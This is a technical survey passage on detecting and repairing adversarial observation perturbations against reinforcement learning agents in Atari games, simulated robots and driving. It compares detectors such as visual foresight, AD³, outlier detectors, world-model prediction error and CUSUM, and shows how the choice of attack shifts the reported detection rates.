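A tester can record the agent working without an attacker, fit a model to the recording, and flag later data that fits the model poorly. The recording can consist of screen frames, actions, sensor readings or the activations inside the policy's network. Fitting the model takes more clean data than setting a threshold, but the model can use information that probing the policy around a single observation would miss, such as where the ball in a video game was a moment earlier.

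The main obstacle is that adversarial perturbations are often smaller than the model's prediction errors. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 0.003, about three quarters of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. To detect such a small change by comparing predicted and observed pixels, a model would have to predict nearly every pixel to within one brightness step. Most of the detectors below therefore either compare something other than raw pixels or work on agents with a few dozen sensor readings and much larger perturbations.

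### Visual foresight: comparing responses to a real and a predicted frame

Lin and colleagues trained a network to predict the current frame from the previous frames and the actions the agent took. Their detector, visual foresight, runs the policy on both the frame that arrived, $x_t$, and the predicted frame, $\hat x_t$. The detection score is the summed difference between the two sets of action probabilities:

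$$D_t=\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid\hat x_t)-\pi(a\mid x_t)\big|$$

The score is 0 if the policy gives the same action probabilities for both frames and 2 if it is certain of a different action on each. Suppose a Pong policy gives "up", "down" and "stay" probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 on the frame it receives. If it gives 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10 on a slightly blurred prediction of the same scene, the score is 0.1. If an attacker has altered the real frame to turn "down" into "up", and the policy gives 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 on the prediction, the score is 1.4.

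The policy amplifies adversarial perturbations more than the frame predictor's errors because the attacker computed the perturbations to change the policy's output. Prediction errors mostly leave that output unchanged, but a predictor with a low average pixel error can still change it by misplacing a ball that covers only a few pixels. The score is also insensitive to perturbations that barely change the action probabilities, so it suits a test that counts only effective perturbations as positives, as Lin and colleagues' test did.

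The training set for each game contained a million frames, about 18.5 hours of play at fifteen decisions a second. During recording, the agent took a random action 30% of the time. These random actions probably help detection during an attack, because they lead the agent into situations it would otherwise reach only when someone was interfering with it.

The test covered DQN agents in Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man, and three attack methods: FGSM, its iterative version, and Carlini and Wagner's method. Lin and colleagues ran each agent five times and compared visual foresight with three detectors designed for images:

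- Feature squeezing filters the image and checks whether the network's output changes.
- An autoencoder compresses the frame and reconstructs it. Lin and colleagues gave theirs the same layout and amount of training data as the frame predictor, but no access to the actions.
- The dropout detector switches off random parts of the policy network, runs it 30 times on the same frame, and measures how much the outputs vary.

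Visual foresight had the better precision-recall curves overall. The published results do not include a true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, so they cannot be compared directly with those of SO-INRD. In a separate run, the attacker perturbed 200 frames in a row, and the score stayed high throughout, even once the predictor was working from perturbed frames.

Lin and colleagues found that more accurate predictions made the detector better at detecting attacks on the Pong agent. They compared predictors saved at different stages of training, from 40,000 to 640,000 iterations. They think the method suits games and controlled settings such as indoor robotics, where the next frame is fairly predictable, but doubt that it would transfer easily to the open world.

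After an alarm, the agent takes the action that the policy prefers on the predicted frame. Tekgul and Marchal rebuilt the method for their own DQN agents and measured the average return over ten episodes, with perturbations of up to 0.01 per value:

| Attack | Pong, undefended | Pong, visual foresight | Freeway, undefended | Freeway, visual foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 |
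| FGSM | −21.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 32.6 |
| UAP-O (same perturbation on every frame) | −19.8 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 25.8 |
| OSFW(U) (same perturbation on every stack) | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0.5 | 20.9 |

The agent recovers fully from FGSM in Pong and almost fully in Freeway. It does much worse when the attacker adds a fixed perturbation throughout the game, probably because the frames the predictor relies on also contain the perturbation.

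Tekgul and Marchal's replication differs from the original method because it compares Q-values instead of action probabilities. For the predicted observation, it measures how far the Q-value of the agent's actual choice falls below that of the preferred action. They set the threshold at 0.01 to get the highest detection rate and the best recovery. Like SO-INRD, a test of the original score would need a softmax temperature. At a temperature of 1 and the Q-value gap of 0.04 reported for Seaquest, reversing the preference between two actions would produce a score of only 0.04.

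### AD³: the usual order of actions

Tekgul and Marchal's own detector, AD³, records only which action follows which and does not use the observations. An agent moving a paddle tends to keep moving it in the same direction for several steps, and an attack disrupts this pattern.

AD³ first estimates the probability of each action given the previous one, from 12 clean episodes. It then scores another 24 clean episodes to set the threshold. During play it keeps a running estimate of the same probabilities for the current episode and measures how far they have moved from the learned ones, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For one previous action $a$, a common form of this is

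$$\sum_b \hat p(b\mid a)\,\log\frac{\hat p(b\mid a)}{p(b\mid a)},$$

where $p$ is the learned probability, $\hat p$ is the estimate from the current episode, and $b$ runs over the possible next actions. Averaging over previous actions gives a single score.

Suppose a clean agent that has just moved up moves up again 90% of the time, and an attack reduces this to 60%. The divergence is

$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.9}+0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.1}\approx0.31.$$

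If the attack only reduces the share to 84%, the shift is a fifth as large, but the divergence is only one eighteenth as large, at about 0.017. The divergence falls much faster than the number of altered actions, which helps explain why AD³ missed attacks in Freeway that changed only 20–30% of the agent's choices.

The running estimate is also unreliable early in an episode, because six actions make 36 ordered pairs and a clean episode needs time to produce enough of each. From chance alone, a clean episode of $n$ steps has an average score of roughly $15/n$, which is 0.25 after 60 steps and 0.04 after 400. This is why AD³ skips the start of each game and why short games of Breakout were a problem for it.

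A long clean stretch before an attack causes the opposite problem. If the attack in the example begins after 1,000 clean transitions from "up" and alters the next 100, the agent still repeats the action 87% of the time over the whole episode. The divergence is then 0.004, about an eightieth of its value for the attacked part alone. Tekgul and Marchal tested attacks that ran throughout the episode, so this dilution did not arise. Estimating the probabilities from only recent steps would reduce it but make the score noisier.

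AD³'s perfect results in Pong also relied on attacked episodes for tuning. Tekgul and Marchal searched for the number of steps to skip, the window length and the threshold percentile that gave the best F1 score for each game and training algorithm, and F1 can only be computed with attacked episodes. The detector learned its action probabilities from clean play.

After an alarm, the agent suspends the game. In ten Pong games per attack, the undefended DQN agent lost every game, and the agent with AD³ lost none, because Tekgul and Marchal did not count a suspended game as a loss. A detector that raised an alarm in every game would do equally well, so the result is useful only alongside AD³'s lack of false alarms in clean Pong games. The result also doesn't show how many points the agent conceded before the alarm, which could not come until nearly 600 steps into the game.

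### Detecting and repairing altered sensor readings

In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) pair a detector with a second network that tries to restore the original observation. They used simulated robots whose observations contain 11 to 376 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds.

Both networks are variational autoencoders with memory. The variational kind adds randomness to the compressed code. Because the detector trains only on clean runs, it should reconstruct ordinary sequences of readings well and altered ones poorly. Its score is the largest reconstruction error among the readings,

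$$\max_i\,|o_{t,i}-o'_{t,i}|,$$

where $o_t$ is the observation and $o'_t$ is the reconstruction.

If the reconstruction stayed at the clean values, a perturbation of 0.15 in one reading would give a score of about 0.15, which is easy to detect as long as errors on clean readings stay well below that. The perturbation budgets in these tests ranged from 0.075 to 0.15. The same score would not reliably detect changes of 0.001 in an Atari frame unless the reconstruction were almost perfect.

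The second network, the denoiser, learns from pairs of altered and original observations. Xiong and colleagues produced these pairs by attacking recorded observations, so the robot never had to act on altered readings during training. They used the "opposite" attack, which changes the policy's action as much as possible, and the Q-function attack, which searches for the change that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value. The test added two methods that the denoiser had not trained on: an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, and a planner that steers the robot through a sequence of bad actions.

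The training set was large, with 10,000 clean runs of 1,000 observations for the three simpler robots and 20,000 for the other two. Xiong and colleagues tested policies from two training algorithms: TD3, whose policies always choose the same action for a given observation, and PPO, whose policies include some randomness. The table gives the return without an attack, and then the returns with and without the defence under whichever of the four attacks hurt the defended agent most:

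| Robot and algorithm | Defended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,506 | 390 | 2,219 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,201 | 271 | 2,615 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 4,712 | 751 | 4,005 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3,980 | −38 | 1,393 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 8,935 | 1,017 | 8,174 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 7,634 | 833 | 3,765 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5,804 | −46 | 2,137 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,538 | −157 | 1,042 |
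| Humanoid, TD3 | 5,438 | 454 | 4,042 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,429 | 396 | 1,695 |

The defence helps in every case, but by widely varying amounts. With the defence, the TD3 agent on HalfCheetah keeps 91% of its return when attacked, while the PPO agent on Ant keeps 19%. Missed attacks cannot easily explain the PPO agent's loss, because the detector missed fewer than 4% of the perturbed observations. Most of the loss probably comes from imperfect denoising. Xiong and colleagues proved, under some assumptions about the policy, that the loss of return is at most proportional to the largest error left after denoising. They measured average errors, which were between 15% and 41% of the perturbation budget under the opposite attack, so occasional errors could be much larger.

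They also compared their repaired agents with agents trained against a learned attacker. Under attack, the repaired agents had a higher average return in six of the ten cases, and four of those six used TD3. Without an attack, they scored higher in nine of the ten.

Xiong and colleagues tuned the threshold to bring missed attacks close to zero and then to maximize the F1 score, rather than fixing the false-positive rate. On clean runs, the least accurate of the ten detectors judged 95% of observations correctly, which is a false-positive rate of 5%. For the PPO agent on Hopper, the F1 score under the opposite attack was 0.82 with almost no misses, which implies that about three flags in ten were false. Here a false flag only replaces a clean reading with an estimate of it, but that many false flags would be a poor result for an alarm that stops a robot.

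### Outlier detectors on the policy's activations

Pintor and colleagues used numbers that the policy already computes instead of building a new model of the environment. Their agent drives a simulated car on a motorway and observes the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. The policy has two hidden layers of 256 units, so each decision produces 512 activations. A standard outlier detector learns what clean activations look like and flags unusual ones, which adds very little computation per step.

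They tried eleven detectors from a software library at their default settings. Some measure the distance to the nearest clean examples, others draw a boundary around the clean data, and others rely on simple statistics such as a histogram for each activation. The attacks pushed the policy towards a chosen behaviour: braking in the middle of the lane, accelerating constantly, or alternating between left and right lane changes.

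Eight of the eleven detectors had an AUC of 1.00 for all three attacks. Isolation forest, which looks for examples that a few random splits can separate from the rest, had 0.99. The minimum covariance determinant, a robust way to estimate how the activations vary together, had 0.94, and the histogram method had 0.90 to 0.91. Pintor and colleagues suggest that skewed distributions may have lowered the weaker methods' scores. The covariance method may also have done worse because they trained it on 500 clean samples, which is fewer than the 512 activations and too few to determine how all of them vary together.

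These AUCs are for the largest perturbation in the test, with a Euclidean length of up to 3.0. Every value lies between 0 and 1, so a perturbation of that length can move nine of them across their full range. Near-perfect detection of such large changes is little evidence that the detector would catch small ones. An AUC reported as 1.00 can also be as low as 0.995 before rounding, which for bell-shaped scores would mean a TPR of about 91% at 1% FPR.

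Pintor and colleagues measured the effect on safety using a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around clean data. They ran it at their 10% FPR and ended each drive at the first alarm. They plotted crash rates over 1,000 episodes for each attack and perturbation size, and the detector prevented crashes that the attacks would otherwise have caused.

False alarms may account for some of the prevented crashes, because they also stop the car. Comparing the detector with a random alarm that has the same FPR would help show how many.

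Wu and colleagues describe a related detector for robots that plan a path through a grid of obstacles. It uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which normal planning data varies, and flags data that lies far from them. The robots learned by Q-learning, so the method does not need a deep network's activations.

### Errors in predicting what happens next

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will develop, and train partly on its predictions. Engineers usually discard the model after training. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, propose keeping it as an alarm. They used DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a policy and a world model together. At each step, the model predicts the next 16 observations, and the score is the average error once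 those observations have arrived:

$$e_t=\frac1{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big|\hat x_{t+i}-x_{t+i}\big|$$

To predict that far ahead, the model assumes that the agent will take the actions its policy would choose in the predicted situations. An attack that changes the agent's later actions should therefore raise the score even if the perturbation is tiny, because the real game departs from the predicted one. The score rises gradually because a sudden change affects only one of the sixteen terms at first.

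Domberg and Schildbach tested physical disturbances rather than adversarial observations. When they raised gravity by 50%, a simulated walking figure fell repeatedly, and the error rose with each fall. They also trained a quadcopter in simulation and hit the real one with a broomstick during flight, which caused a clear peak in the error. In the simulated version of that test, the error stayed below 0.25 in normal flight and rose above 0.5 after the blow.

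A simulated robot arm shows how hard it can be to choose a threshold. The smoothed error peaked at about 1.5 while the arm was picking up a ball normally, then fell to about 0.4 once the ball was in place. A fault in the elbow joint later raised it to about 1.0. Any single threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have caused a false alarm during the pickup. Separate thresholds for the two phases would work in this case. Domberg and Schildbach suggest monitoring individual readings instead, because a local fault can produce a large error in one reading and hardly affect the overall average. They propose responding with an emergency stop but did not measure how often it would trigger wrongly.

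Mittag and colleagues evaluate a similar idea in their fault benchmark. Their prediction-based detector uses an ensemble of networks that each predict a range of possible next states from the current state and action. The score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the closest sampled prediction. Using the closest prediction avoids penalising transitions that are possible but not typical under the ensemble. A comparison detector computes statistics such as averages, slopes and variances over a window of recent steps, and measures how unusual they are.

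They fitted every detector to the same 30 clean runs of a simulated moon lander, then tested it on 20 runs for each of nine faults. The results below are averages over the faults. The delay is capped at 334 steps, and runs without an alarm count as 334.

| Detector | AUC | FPR at 95% TPR | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of recent steps | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
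| How common the state is | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

No detector was best for every fault. A detector based on the statistics of recent steps separated sensor noise from clean readings with an AUC of 0.999, but its AUC was only 0.533 when the fault replaced each reading with an earlier one. Prediction error did better on that fault, but its AUC was still only 0.697. This fault is hard to detect because the old readings are normal apart from their timing.

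Results for faults are only a rough guide to adversarial observations, because an attacker selects the rare small changes that affect the policy most, while a fault may have to be large to do harm. These detectors' performance depends heavily on the size of the change. When Mittag and colleagues varied the strength of one fault, which exaggerated the lander's movements, the AUC of prediction error fell from 0.927 at severity 0.8 to 0.608 at severity 0.1.

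### CUSUM: adding up small deviations

A detector that judges each step separately discards a score that is slightly too high, even if the previous twenty were slightly too high as well. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. If $e_t$ is the score at step $t$ and $\nu$ is its clean average, the total is

$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k).$$

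The slack $k$ makes the total drift down during normal operation, and the maximum stops it from going below zero. Without the maximum, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total that an attack would first have to cancel.

In the following example, the clean average is 1.0, the slack is 0.5 and the alarm level for the total is 2.0. The attack begins at step 4. A detector with a per-step threshold of 2.5 would miss the attack.

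| Step | Score $e_t$ | Change ($e_t-1.5$) | Total $g_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 4 (attack begins) | 2.1 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.9 | +0.4 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2.3 | +0.8 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 2.3 (alarm) |

The slack determines which attacks make the total keep growing. If an attack raises the score by an average of $\Delta$ on a share $q$ of steps, the total grows by about $q\Delta-k$ per step. With a rise of 1.1 and a slack of 0.5, the attacker has to alter more than 45% of observations for the total to keep growing. If the attacker alters only one in four, each altered observation adds 0.6 to the total, and the clean steps that follow remove it. A smaller slack would catch less frequent attacks, but it would also let ordinary fluctuations build up.

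The operator also has to reset the total after an alarm. If an attack adds 0.6 per step for 100 steps, the total reaches 60, and in normal operation it falls by only 0.5 per step. Without a reset, the alarm would continue for another 116 steps after the attack ends. Because alarms can persist like this, it makes more sense to set the alarm level using whole episodes than using the share of flagged steps. The operator can record the highest total in each clean episode and choose a level that only 1% of those episodes exceed.

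Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that real disturbances often persist, as when a smudge on a camera lens causes the same error in frame after frame. Earlier tests mostly used noise that was independent from one step to the next. They therefore built tests with noise $Y_t$ that carries over between steps,

$$Y_t=\phi\,Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,$$

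where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh noise and $\phi$ controls how much of the previous value remains. With $\phi=0.95$, the noise wanders slowly instead of jumping about. They added it to the observation in one set of tests and to the environment's actual state in another.

Existing detectors, including one based on prediction error, failed in these tests. Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER, calculates many statistics from the sequence of observations, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between each value and earlier ones. An ensemble of isolation forests then scores how unusual those statistics are. DEXTER had higher AUCs than the existing detectors, and a version with a CUSUM, DEXTER+C, needed significantly fewer steps to raise an alarm.

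Later results for CUSUM are less encouraging. In the moon-lander benchmark, its average AUC was slightly below chance. In the more recent study by Mittag and colleagues, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.50, compared with 0.69 to 0.87 for prediction error. Adding a CUSUM to DEXTER raised its lowest AUC from 0.51 to 0.57 but reduced its highest from 0.77 to 0.71.

One likely cause is drift in the underlying score. If the clean average rises by 0.6 late in an episode and the slack is 0.5, the total grows by 0.1 per step even though nothing is wrong, and reaches 30 after 300 steps. CUSUM was one of the benchmark's detectors whose scores rose late in fault-free runs. Accumulating a score is therefore worthwhile only if its clean average is stable. A tester can first subtract the clean average for each phase of the episode, or use a score such as prediction error that already adjusts for the situation.

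### How the response changes the cost of a false alarm

The false-positive rate an operator can accept depends on what the agent does after an alarm. Suppose an agent earns one point per step in a 1,000-step episode, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of clean observations. If the agent repairs each flagged observation, and each unnecessary repair lowers its score by half a point, it loses five points. If it stops permanently at the first alarm and the false flags are independent, it runs for about 100 steps and loses 900 points. If the false flags instead come in runs averaging ten steps, it runs for about 620 steps and loses 380 points.

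Repairing an observation after a false alarm does little harm when the restored observation is close to the original. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the defended agents kept between 91% and 100% of their ordinary return when there was no attack, despite an FPR of up to 5%. Their choice of a threshold that flags too much is therefore reasonable, since a missed attack can make a robot fall over.

The same reasoning applies to substituting an action, if the substitute is good. Visual foresight lowered the Freeway agent's score from 34 to 32 without an attack, while a hardened agent in Tekgul and Marchal's comparison scored 30. Lin and colleagues also tried replacing the agent's choice with a random action after each alarm, but the agent's return under attack was then not competitive. A random action can be as harmful as the one the attacker induces, and after a false alarm it replaces a choice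 that was probably right.

Stopping suits tasks where failure is much worse than an unfinished job and the agent can stop safely. A car can pull over if there is an emergency lane, but a quadcopter that cuts its motors falls. An operator who chooses this response needs to measure the FPR per episode and keep it low enough that most clean episodes reach the end.

Correct alarms can cause harm too. If an alarm stops the agent, an attacker who only wants to keep the agent from working can trigger the alarm by sending an obviously altered observation. Repairing the observation or substituting an action prevents this, as long as the repaired observation or substitute action is good enough for the agent to continue.

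## How the choice of attack changes the measured detection rate

In 2023, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested three detectors against six attack methods in seven Atari games, with every threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. Two of the detectors, SO-INRD and FO-INRD, were their own, and the third, OAO, came from image classification. The agents were double deep Q-networks (DDQNs). There appears to be no published replication of these results.

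### Three detectors, six attacks, seven games

The table gives the true-positive rate in per cent. The last column is the average over the seven games.

| Attack | Detector | River Raid | Road Runner | Alien | Seaquest | Boxing | Pong | Robotank | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | SO-INRD | 99.7 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| | FO-INRD | 99.0 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 79.3 | 62.2 | 41.3 | 77.1 |
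| | OAO | 68.1 | 76.7 | 88.5 | 40.3 | 26.4 | 42.4 | 91.1 | 61.9 |
| MI-FGSM | SO-INRD | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 91.0 | 100 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| | FO-INRD | 95.2 | 86.3 | 99.1 | 98.1 | 82.7 | 62.2 | 47.0 | 81.5 |
| | OAO | 77.5 | 55.4 | 92.9 | 58.1 | 49.9 | 67.9 | 77.7 | 68.5 |
| Nesterov | SO-INRD | 99.5 | 98.9 | 99.6 | 95.2 | 86.5 | 100 | 95.4 | 96.4 |
| | FO-INRD | 99.0 | 71.4 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 74.6 | 63.3 | 57.4 | 80.5 |
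| | OAO | 78.5 | 64.6 | 92.5 | 67.1 | 51.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 71.2 |
| DeepFool | SO-INRD | 91.4 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 95.1 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 92.9 |
| | FO-INRD | 84.1 | 84.7 | 93.6 | 77.7 | 92.8 | 79.6 | 26.8 | 77.0 |
| | OAO | 39.7 | 44.7 | 61.1 | 23.4 | 38.1 | 36.7 | 60.7 | 43.5 |
| Carlini and Wagner | SO-INRD | 91.0 | 98.8 | 94.5 | 72.3 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 71.3 | 85.5 |
| | FO-INRD | 69.5 | 59.4 | 64.2 | 51.6 | 78.5 | 49.4 | 11.9 | 54.9 |
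| | OAO | 3.6 | 11.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Elastic Net | SO-INRD | 77.7 | 94.3 | 87.5 | 68.7 | 77.0 | 73.6 | 81.5 | 80.0 |
| | FO-INRD | 68.5 | 45.4 | 56.1 | 50.2 | 74.3 | 36.1 | 21.2 | 50.3 |
| | OAO | 12.4 | 21.0 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 15.0 | 9.2 | 5.6 | 10.1 |

SO-INRD has the highest detection rate in 40 of the 42 combinations of attack and game. FO-INRD beats it only on the Nesterov attack, by 0.1 percentage points in Alien and 2.7 in Seaquest. But even SO-INRD misses a fifth of Elastic Net's perturbations on average, compared with one in 500 of FGSM's.

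OAO's detection rate depends much more on the attack. It catches about two thirds of the perturbations from FGSM and the two related attacks, but only 3.6% of those from Carlini and Wagner's method, compared with the 1% that random flagging would catch. FO-INRD's detection rate depends as much on the game as on the attack. For FGSM, it ranges from 41.3% in Robotank to 99.0% in River Raid.

The study's main text gives no error bars and omits the perturbation sizes and success rates of the six attacks. The large gaps in the table are unlikely to be noise, but a difference of a point or two could easily disappear if the agents were retrained.

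### Choosing the winner by choosing the attacks

In Alien, OAO has a higher detection rate than FO-INRD on FGSM (88.5% against 80.3%) but a much lower one on Carlini and Wagner's attack (1.8% against 64.2%). A paper that tested only one of these attacks would therefore recommend the detector that does worse on the other, even if it reported its results accurately.

OAO beats FO-INRD in seven of the 42 combinations, all of them in Alien, Pong or Robotank. Robotank could mislead a tester most, because OAO wins on four of the six attacks there. A tester who used only those four would report average detection rates of 76% for OAO and 43% for FO-INRD. The test would look thorough because it included four attack methods, one of them DeepFool, but it would not show that OAO misses about 96% of the perturbations from the other two.

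The choice of attack also changes the measured detection rate for image classifiers. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), an existing detector called MD caught 95% of the images altered by PGD, and another called FS caught 70%. On Carlini and Wagner's attack, MD caught 60% and FS caught 93%.

The statistic used to summarise a table like this can also determine which detector ranks first. In Robotank, OAO has the higher mean detection rate over all six attacks (52% against 34%), but FO-INRD has the higher worst-case rate (11.9% against 3.2%).

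A mean over attacks assumes the attacker picks a method at random from the tester's list. The mean also depends on how many similar methods are on the list. Half the attacks in the 2023 test (FGSM, MI-FGSM and the Nesterov variant) are closely related. OAO's mean over all 42 combinations is 43%. If the tester added five more FGSM variants that OAO caught 67% of the time, the mean would rise to 54% without any change to the detector.

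An attacker who can choose a method will prefer one that the detector misses, so the worst case is a better guide to security. The lowest detection rate in each game, averaged over the seven games, is 79% for SO-INRD, 49% for FO-INRD and 4% for OAO. Adding attacks to the test can lower these averages but can't raise them, even if the added attacks are easy to detect.

The worst-case detection rate may depend on a single noisy result. A harmless attack that is too small to detect can make it misleadingly low, so it is only meaningful if every attack in the test does real damage. It also doesn't show which attack caused the failure, which an engineer needs to know to fix the detector. The best choice is to publish the full table and use the worst case as the headline figure.

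### Size, margin and number of steps

The attacks differ in at least three ways that could affect detection: how much they change the observation, how strongly the policy prefers the wrong action afterwards, and how many optimisation steps they take.

The simplest explanation for the difference in detection rates is perturbation size. FGSM uses its full perturbation budget even when a tenth of it would have changed the agent's action, whereas Carlini and Wagner's method searches for a smaller perturbation that still changes the action. If a detector responds to perturbation size, it will detect FGSM more easily.

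A larger perturbation can be easier to detect with little change in its effect on the agent. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* reports results for PGD attacks on a Freeway agent with a defence that removes noise from its observations. When the PGD budget rose from 1/255 to 15/255, the error of an autoencoder trained on clean frames rose from 3.45 to 4.36. The attack changed almost the same share of actions at both budgets (3.5% and 3.2%), and the agent's average score fell only from 30 to 29. Testing with only the larger budget would make an autoencoder-based detector look better, even though the attack was no more effective against this agent.

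The margin by which the wrong action leads probably explains much of OAO's difficulty. OAO adds noise and measures how far the log-odds shift away from the preferred action. Suppose that on a clean Pong observation "down" leads "up" by 0.3 in logits. FGSM overshoots and leaves "up" ahead by 2.0, a swing of 2.3. Carlini and Wagner's method, with its confidence parameter at zero, stops when "up" is barely ahead, a swing of about 0.3. If noise undoes half of each swing, the shifts are 1.15 for FGSM and 0.15 for Carlini and Wagner. With the clean mean of 0.1 and standard deviation of 0.15 from the earlier example, OAO flags the FGSM observation, which is 7.0 standard deviations above the clean mean, but misses the Carlini and Wagner observation, which is only 0.3 above it.

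DeepFool doesn't fit this explanation perfectly. It also stops soon after the action changes, yet OAO detects 43.5% of its perturbations. This may be because DeepFool doesn't shrink the perturbation once the action has changed, so it may leave a longer perturbation and a larger lead than Carlini and Wagner's method does.

The confidence setting could also help explain why two studies of OAO disagree so strongly. Hosseini and colleagues measured their 96.6% rate on images, using an attack with a confidence of 50. They also used different data and a different noise level, so confidence may not account for the whole gap. Still, readers can infer little about how hard an attack is to detect from the name "Carlini and Wagner" alone.

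The effect of extra steps depends on the detector. SO-INRD's mean detection rate falls from 99.8% on single-step FGSM to 98.3% on MI-FGSM and 96.4% on Nesterov, while OAO's rises from 61.9% to 68.5% and 71.2%. A smaller perturbation and a larger margin for the wrong action would together produce this pattern. With the same budget, an iterative attack can leave some values short of the limit, so its perturbation is smaller and perhaps harder for SO-INRD to detect. It also uses the budget more efficiently, so the wrong action may end up further ahead, which makes the attack easier for OAO to detect. However, OAO's rate falls from FGSM to Nesterov in Road Runner and Robotank. Without the budgets, we also can't rule out that the three attacks simply had different perturbation sizes.

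### The curvature theory and the order of the attacks

SO-INRD's theory assumes that the attacker minimises the loss plus a distance penalty. Carlini and Wagner's method does almost exactly that, and single-step FGSM fits the assumption worst. Yet FGSM has the highest mean detection rate and Carlini and Wagner's attack the second lowest. If this assumption were the main reason that SO-INRD works, the order should be close to the reverse.

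Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen read their results more favourably, because scores rose under all six attacks, as the theory predicts. The order of the attacks doesn't strictly contradict the proposition, because the proposition only sets a minimum for the curvature. The curvature at an FGSM observation can be far above that minimum for an unrelated reason.

With that defence, the proposition still holds, and the theory may be one reason SO-INRD can detect Carlini and Wagner's perturbations at least some of the time. It doesn't explain why FGSM's perturbations are even easier to detect, which is probably due to the size of the change.

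Elastic Net is the hardest attack for SO-INRD in every game except Robotank, and here the theory may help after all. The method adds a penalty on the summed change, which has a sharp corner at zero. For one input value that the attacker could change by $x$, the objective near $x=0$ is approximately

$$c\,J(0)+c\,J'(0)\,x+\tfrac{c}{2}J''(0)\,x^2+\lambda_1|x|.$$

Leaving the value unchanged is a local minimum if $c\,|J'(0)|<\lambda_1$, however negative the curvature $J''(0)$ is. With $c=1$, $\lambda_1=0.5$, a slope of −0.2 and a curvature of −8, changing the value by 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.0024 but adds 0.005 to the penalty, so the attacker leaves the value unchanged.

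In six games, SO-INRD does worse on Elastic Net than on Carlini and Wagner's attack. This may be because the proposition requires a penalty with bounded curvature, and Elastic Net's penalty has a corner wherever a value is unchanged. Elastic Net leaves many values unchanged, so the theory sets no minimum for the curvature in those directions, yet SO-INRD's step changes nearly all the values, including those. But FO-INRD, which takes its step in a random direction, shows the same pattern in the same six games, and a sparse perturbation may simply be harder to detect.

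A tester could separate these explanations with three experiments on the same clean observations:

1. Shrink each FGSM perturbation to the length that Carlini and Wagner's method reached on that observation, and keep the cases where the action still changes. If SO-INRD's rate falls to about the same level, size explains the gap.
2. Run Carlini and Wagner's method for longer, so that it gets closer to a minimum, while holding $c$ and the confidence fixed. The theory predicts that the lowest scores will rise.
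3. Raise the confidence in stages. If OAO's rate climbs steeply, its failure comes from small margins.

### Using detectors to score attacks

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an attack called AAT, in which a transformer network generates each perturbation from the recent history of the game. The paper uses two image detectors to measure how well AAT and eight other attacks avoid detection. The first detector, EPS-AD, compares inputs with natural samples using a statistic computed from noisy copies. The second, Layer Regression (LR), relies on attacks affecting some layers of a network more than others. Each detector received 1,000 perturbed observations per attack. The table gives the percentage flagged for seven of the nine attacks.

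| Attack | EPS-AD, Pong | EPS-AD, Seaquest | EPS-AD, Qbert | LR, Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83 | 87 | 79 | 77 |
| Skip (attacks only selected frames) | 74 | 65 | 67 | 54 |
| EDGE (uses Carlini and Wagner's method) | 63 | 64 | 61 | 71 |
| PA-AD (learns the attack by reinforcement learning) | 52 | 66 | 59 | 64 |
| AdvRL-GAN (uses a generative network) | 43 | 65 | 56 | 34 |
| PIA (treats attack and defence as a game) | 44 | 49 | 44 | 41 |
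| AAT | 45 | 43 | 47 | 35 |

FGSM is again the easiest to detect. The paper concludes that AAT evades detection effectively, but AAT has the lowest detection rate in only one of these four columns. The order of the attacks also depends on the detector. In Pong, EPS-AD flags Skip more often than it flags EDGE, while LR flags EDGE more often.

The paper doesn't state a false-positive rate or a threshold, so its percentages are hard to interpret. EPS-AD flagged 45% of AAT's observations in Pong. If the scores for clean and attacked observations are normally distributed with the same spread, a false-positive rate of 1% would imply an AUC of 0.94, and AAT would be far from undetectable. A false-positive rate of 10% would imply an AUC of 0.79, and at 45% the detector would do no better than chance.

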